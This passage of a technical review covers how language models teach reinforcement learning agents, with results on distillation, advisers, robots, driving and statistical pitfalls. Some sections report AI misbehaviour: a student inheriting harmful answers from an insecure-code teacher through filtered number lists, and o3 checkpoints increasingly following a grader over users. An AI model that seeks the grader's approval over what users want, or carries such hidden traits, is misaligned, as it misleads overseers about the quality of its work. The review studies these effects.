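| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (1.5 billion parameters) | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Student: Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Student: R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
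| Student: Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

For the teacher, "before" and "after" mean before and after its own reinforcement learning. Training the smallest student took about four hours on eight GPUs, not counting the teacher's training. The students' training included no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they would also learn any bad habit the teacher had picked up from its reinforcement learning.

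Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, guard against this by keeping the check on the student's answers. Their student computes its ordinary GRPO update g. The change in the teacher's preferences gives a direction d, with length 1, and the program enlarges only the part of the update that lies along it:

g̃ = g + λ(d · g)d.

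The program also enlarges the parts of the student's update that point the opposite way from the teacher's change, though only gradually at first. The teacher therefore affects how fast the student learns from its rewards, but it cannot set a separate goal. Students with 8 billion parameters reached the level of their 4-billion-parameter teachers with 33–67% fewer updates than under GRPO, and then kept improving. In another test, one student overtook four specialised teachers.

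If all the student's attempts fail, g is zero and so is g̃. The teacher in this method can therefore speed up learning from successes, but it cannot provide the first success the way LUFFY or a critique can.

Other designs have produced students that surpass their teachers. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds the difference between two small models to the student's own base model and uses the result as the teacher. Students improved even when every model that supplied the guidance was weaker than they were. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) reports a student that outperformed several specialised teachers of its own size. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a weaker model was given the correct answers and rewrote the student's failed solutions. The student averaged 65.6, only about one point more than with the better version of GRPO. All these students were tested without their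 teachers, so the improvement is in their own weights.

### Training the teacher to teach

The teachers described so far had learned to solve problems. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, instead trained Reinforcement-Learned Teachers to explain them. The teacher receives each question with its correct solution and writes a step-by-step explanation connecting the two. Its reward depends on the probability that a student model assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. Every explanation earns a useful reward, which avoids the problem of groups in which every attempt fails, and the teacher doesn't need to be able to solve the questions itself. On its own, this reward would also favor explanations that simply give away the solution.

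Students then learned by imitating the explanations. Sakana AI compared a teacher with 7 billion parameters with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, on the same questions and averaged the students' scores on three mathematics and science tests. Students with 7 billion parameters scored 26.3% with the small teacher and 18.9% with DeepSeek-R1. Students with 32 billion parameters scored 37.6% and 34.4%, respectively. The gain persisted without the explanations, which were not available during the tests. Students that started from the small teacher's explanations also reached a higher level after their own reinforcement learning.

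In *Advisor Models*, by contrast, only the adviser learns. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train small open models to write advice for commercial models that the researchers could not modify. The adviser's reward depends on how well the advised model performs. On a set of tax calculations, advice from an untrained adviser lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini from 64.8% to 52.0%, while advice from the trained adviser raised it to 76.8%. The same trained adviser raised the accuracy of the much stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%, although it had not trained with that model. The test had only 25 questions, so the gain for GPT-5.2 amounts to between four and five more correct answers.

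On a translation task, the adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 but raised the score of GPT-5, a stronger model, only from 46.2 to 47.8, probably because GPT-5 already knew most of what the adviser had learned. These gains disappear when the adviser is removed, because the advice doesn't change the advised model itself.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student trained on a teacher's text can pick up preferences that the text does not appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and used a program to remove everything except the numbers. They trained a second copy of the original model on these lists and asked it for its favourite animal. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Training on numbers from a teacher without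 the instruction had no such effect.

Teachers passed on harmful traits in the same way. One teacher had learned to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, while students of normal teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

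The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so the trait was probably not in the meaning of the numbers. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If one of two identical networks is changed by a small training step, training the other to imitate it on any inputs moves the other in broadly the same direction.

Li and colleagues found that distillation works best when teacher and student reason in similar ways. The easiest way to arrange this is to choose a teacher with the same base model as the student, but hidden traits also pass most easily between such models. Filtering for correct answers, as LUFFY does, would not remove such a trait, because the number lists that passed on traits also contained nothing visibly wrong.

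### Learning to please the grader

Small policies exploit a faulty reward when they happen upon behaviour that triggers it. A language model can also reason about what the grader will reward. This reasoning is hard to detect from the model's behaviour, because in most training tasks the best way to score well is to do what the user asked.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, separated the two motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often. The run had thus strengthened a tendency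 to seek the grader's approval, as well as the skills the tasks were meant to teach.

The risk is greatest when a language model does the grading. GOLF's students also trained on open-ended writing and conversation, where no program can check the answer. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters supplied both the rewards and the critiques, and GPT-4o judged the final tests. Using a second judge can expose tricks that work only on the first, but not tricks that exploit a weakness both judges share.

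## Results on robots and vehicles, and weaknesses the experiments share

Most of the small policies described so far played games or controlled simulated robots. Real machines are a harder test because their motors and sensors are imperfect, a fall can break them, and running one for a million attempts is impractical. Researchers therefore usually train the student policy in simulation, with the language model's help, and then test it on hardware.

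### From simulation to a real robot

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, extended Eureka's search for reward code to two physical machines, a small four-legged robot and a robot hand. GPT-4 helped only to design the training, in three stages:

1. GPT-4 writes reward functions, as in Eureka, but with instructions to keep the movement smooth and safe. A first student trains with the best one.
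2. A program changes one physical property of the simulator at a time, such as friction, and records the range in which this student still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 reads these ranges and decides which properties to vary during the final training, and by how much. The variation prepares the student for a real world that differs from the simulator.

For each task, GPT-4 proposed 16 sets of ranges. The team trained students on each set with three seeds and tested all 16 designs on the real machine. On a five-metre track with a target speed of 2 metres per second, the four-legged robot averaged 1.66 metres per second with GPT-4's designs and 1.32 with an existing human design. The best of the 16 reached 1.83, but finding it required testing all of them on the robot, so the average is the fairer figure. The human design also had the broader aim of training the robot to run at many speeds.

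Most of the gain in speed came from GPT-4's ranges. With GPT-4's reward and the human-designed ranges, the robot ran at 1.35, barely faster than with the fully human design. GPT-4 also needed the measurements from the second stage. Without them, 15 of 16 policies moved so jerkily that they were dangerous.

A good score in simulation could be misleading. Without the safety instructions, and with no variation in the physics, the simulated robot ran at 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.70 with the instructions. But it had learned to drag three feet and a hip, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. With the instructions, the real robot ran at 1.21 metres per second.

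The robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible. GPT-4's designs averaged 4.67 radians, compared with 3.24 for the human design, and the best reached 9.39. However, the hand held the cube for an average of only 16.3 seconds with GPT-4's designs, while it never dropped the cube with the human design. In a third task, the four-legged robot balanced on a yoga ball for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, but there was no earlier design for comparison.

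In *ExploRLLM*, Ma, Luijkx and colleagues (2024) taught a robot arm to put letter-shaped objects into coloured bowls. GPT-4 wrote programs that choose an object and a place to grip it, and the student, a SAC learner, followed these programs on some of its training steps. All training was in simulation. Following the programs on 10–50% of steps worked well, but at 70% the average return on the simpler task fell below the return from the programs alone, because the student collected too little experience of its own.

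The team then tested the students on a physical arm, with 15 attempts in each condition. When the arm had to move one named letter, it succeeded 10 times with familiar letters and 8 times when the set included a new one. When it had to sort all the letters, it succeeded 6 and 5 times, respectively. Ten successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 42% to 85%. The team tried no other method on the physical arm, so these attempts can't show that the teacher helped. The finished system still used a vision-language model to find the objects.

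### Learning on the machine itself

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance*, trained a robot arm on real hardware from the start. Their system, AGPS, measures how far the arm's behaviour has drifted from a set of expert demonstrations. When the drift passes a threshold, AGPS pauses and queries Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 235 billion parameters. The model either plans a corrective movement or defines a box that the arm may not leave. On two of the three tasks, the number of queries fell to nearly zero as the student improved.

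The student learned to plug in a USB connector in 8 minutes and to hang a decorative knot on a hook in 50 minutes, succeeding in ten out of ten trials on each task. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. A student that received corrections from a person learned more slowly, and on the knot task it still had no successes shortly before 42 minutes. Chen, Zou and colleagues attribute the slow start to inconsistent corrections, so the student might have learned faster with a more skilled operator.

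AGPS replaces only the human corrections. People still recorded the demonstrations, supplied 1,200 labelled examples to train the program that recognises success, and reset the scene by hand.

Coding agents can take over some of this work. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, let agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 run the training of physical robot arms. With human feedback, the agents first wrote code that detects success and resets the scene. They then revised the training code by themselves, based on the results of real attempts. Reaching near-perfect success at inserting pins into holes took more than 1.5 hours with one robot and about 40 minutes with eight robots and eight agents.

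The paper's headline success rate of 99% allows eight retries, so a policy that fails more than half of its single attempts could still reach it. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) also notes that the agents can choose among reinforcement learning, imitation and hand-written rules, and that not every resulting controller uses all three, so the rate doesn't measure reinforcement learning alone.

Reward code can be unreliable on real machines too. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports a test of whether reward functions score successful attempts above failed ones, using recordings of a robot that people operated by remote control. Functions that a language model wrote without extra guidance did so only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a causal model of the task guided the writing, the rate was 96.5%. No student trained on the robot with these rewards, so their effect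 on learning is unknown.

### Vehicles, traffic signals and buildings

*TeLL-Drive* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to teach a student agent to drive by choosing among five manoeuvres, such as slowing down or turning left. The model taught only during the first 10% of training, which lasted at least 100,000 steps. A limit on how far the student's policy could diverge from the teacher's was tight at first and then loosened.

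In simulation, the student succeeded 88% of the time at turning left across traffic at a junction without signals, 91% at merging and 100% on a four-lane road. The best unaided learners scored 74%, 83% and 88%. The student took about 0.004 seconds to make a decision. Dilu, a system in which a language model drives, took 3.9 seconds per decision at the junction, long enough for the car to travel about 29 metres at its average speed.

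Xu, Liu and colleagues then had the student drive a real car on a test site, where it had to turn left among virtual vehicles. They describe two runs, one in which the car gave way and one in which it went first. These runs show that the policy can operate a car in real time, but two chosen cases are not enough to estimate a success rate. In simulation, the student had failed at this kind of junction 12% of the time.

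*LATS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help train traffic-signal controllers. The model turns a description of each junction into a list of numbers that captures its layout and traffic, rather than suggesting actions or rewards. A small network learns to produce similar numbers from the junction's own sensor data, and the student uses them as extra input. The finished student therefore doesn't need the teacher, as it usually would when advice is part of its input. LATS did better than conventional controllers, language models acting alone and other reinforcement learning methods, but these results come only from simulations of a grid of 25 identical junctions and of Monaco with 28 different ones.

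Language models for heating and cooling often serve purposes other than teaching reinforcement learning agents. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review, cites models that schedule equipment directly and others that explain a controller's policy to people.

No research paper appears to describe a student that was taught by a language model and is now in routine use on roads, in buildings or in factories. Companies may use such systems without publishing about them, but for now the public evidence comes from trials.

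### Tasks the teacher may already know

A different problem with the small tasks is that code and solutions for FrozenLake, Taxi and MiniGrid are widely available online. When GuidedSAC's language model wrote optimal rules for Taxi, it may have worked them out or remembered them, and only the ability to work them out would help a designer with a new task.

Remembered knowledge can still be useful. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a case study on a four-legged robot, the agent adapted reward terms it found in public code instead of inventing its own. This approach is sensible, but it works only where someone has already solved a similar problem.

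One way to test whether a model relies on memory is to rename everything in the task. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new planning problems in eight standard domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They replaced every name with a random string and counted how many problems each model solved.

| Model | Original names | Random names |
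|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The older models depended heavily on the names, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly needed them. Its written reasoning showed that it still recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. But it lost only seven problems in the four it didn't recognise, so memory of the ones it recognised can't explain most of its success.

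A drop in score after objects are given random names doesn't prove that a model was repeating memorized solutions, because random names also remove ordinary meaning. A teacher's usefulness on the key-and-door task relies on the ordinary use of keys, which the name "xq7" hides. A better test would keep the meaning and change the solution, for instance by making the red key open only the blue door and stating this rule in the prompt. A model would then have to use the stated rule to succeed, because the familiar solution would fail.

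Ma, Liang and colleagues checked for memorisation differently, by having GPT-4 produce the ranges without the measurements from the second stage. If it had memorised the published ranges for their robot, it should still have produced sensible ones. It didn't, and they conclude that leaked solutions played no part. But the check covers only the ranges, and GPT-4 could still have known published reward code for walking robots.

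### What a handful of seeds can show

Many of the experiments in earlier sections used between three and ten seeds. ExploRLLM, with six, shows how much uncertainty that leaves. In simulation, the unaided student had an average success rate of 0.56 on the simpler task, with a standard deviation of 0.40 across seeds. The standard error, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of seeds:

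0.40 / √6 = 0.16.

With six seeds, a 95% interval extends about 2.57 standard errors either side of the average. For the unaided student, that is 0.14 to 0.98, which is too wide to tell whether the student typically fails or succeeds. The guided student scored 0.86 with a standard deviation of only 0.05, but the gap of 30 percentage points isn't statistically clear, because the interval for the difference runs from −0.12 to 0.72. Narrowing the unaided student's interval to 0.1 either side would take more than 60 seeds.

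Unaided runs tended either to learn the task or to fail completely, which the average does not show. Four runs at 0.84 and two at zero would give the same average and nearly the same spread. If a third of all runs fail, a researcher who tries four seeds has a one in five chance of seeing no failures, and would then conclude that the student needs no teacher.

A few seeds are enough when the effect is very large. On the longer sorting task, the unaided student never learned, and its returns were lower than the guided student's by much more than the variation between seeds.

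Choosing how many seeds to run is a well-known problem. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number for a given risk of error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) re-examined results on a set of Atari games and found that average scores alone often led to different conclusions from a fuller statistical analysis. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarks, found in its tests that confidence intervals became trustworthy only with at least 100 seeds per algorithm and task.

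Running many seeds is rarely practical when each run includes thousands of queries, but small simulated tasks allow far more than four. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used the same 50 seeds for every method and reported confidence intervals. When all 50 runs of a method reached a given stage, the interval for its success rate was 92.9% to 100%. With four seeds, the number used in *MIRA*, the same formula would give 51% to 100% if all four runs succeeded.

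### Weak baselines, human hints and missing controls

Running more seeds does not correct an unfair comparison. In TeLL-Drive's merging task, one unaided learner succeeded 83% of the time, another succeeded 30% of the time, and the third, which drove far faster than the others at 28 metres per second, never succeeded. These differences suggest that the settings or the reward did not suit some of the algorithms, and that more tuning might have narrowed the gap between them and the taught student. Xu, Liu and colleagues also trained their own network without the teacher, which is a better comparison. The teacher still sped up learning and raised the final reward at the junction and in merging, but it made little difference on the four-lane road.

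Prompts often contain part of the answer. DrEureka's prompt for running gives the robot's target body height, 0.34 metres. AGPS's prompt lists the stages of hanging an object: lift it, move it above the hook and lower it. For plugging in a connector, it also specifies a typical margin of 1 to 1.5 centimetres for the box around the socket. Chen, Zou and colleagues credit this box for the fast learning on the USB task, so some of the credit belongs to the person who wrote the prompt. A fair baseline would give the unaided student the same facts, for example as a fixed box.

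Many studies also don't test the teacher acting alone, so readers can't tell whether the student learned something new or only copied a competent teacher. ExploRLLM and AGPS both include this test.

| Task | Teacher alone | Unaided student | Taught student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploRLLM, one letter (simulated) | 60% | 56% | 86% |
| ExploRLLM, all letters (simulated) | 38% | did not learn | 70% |
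| AGPS, USB connector (physical) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| AGPS, decorative knot (physical) | 90% | 0% | 100% |

The student can't have learned to insert the USB connector by copying the vision-language model, because the model never managed to insert it. The model couldn't locate the socket precisely enough, but it could show the student roughly where to practise. The knot result looks the same in the table's last two columns, but there the student may have learned mostly by following the model, which hung the knot in nine of ten trials by itself. The student's one extra success in ten is no evidence that it surpassed its teacher.

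### Teachers that newer models have overtaken

DrEureka and ExploRLLM used GPT-4, TeLL-Drive used GPT-4o-mini, and many of the game experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. In the planning test by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems and GPT-5 solved 205. A student that failed because its teacher planned badly might succeed with a current model, and a modest gain with an old teacher might now be much larger.

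Better planning won't remove every failure. All three agents in ENPIRE used models from 2026 and solved the task of pushing a T-shaped block in simulation, but two then failed on the real robots, where friction and movement vary between attempts. Results that depend on the student's learning algorithm should also remain valid longer than results about a particular teacher. For example, PPO will still miscalculate its updates if it treats the teacher's actions as its own, however good those actions are.

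The missing control also matters more with stronger teachers. GPT-4's programs sorted all the letters in only 38% of simulated attempts, so the student had plenty of room to do better. If a current model wrote a program that sorted them every time, an equally good student would be worth training only if it ran faster, cost less or worked better in conditions the program wasn't written to handle.
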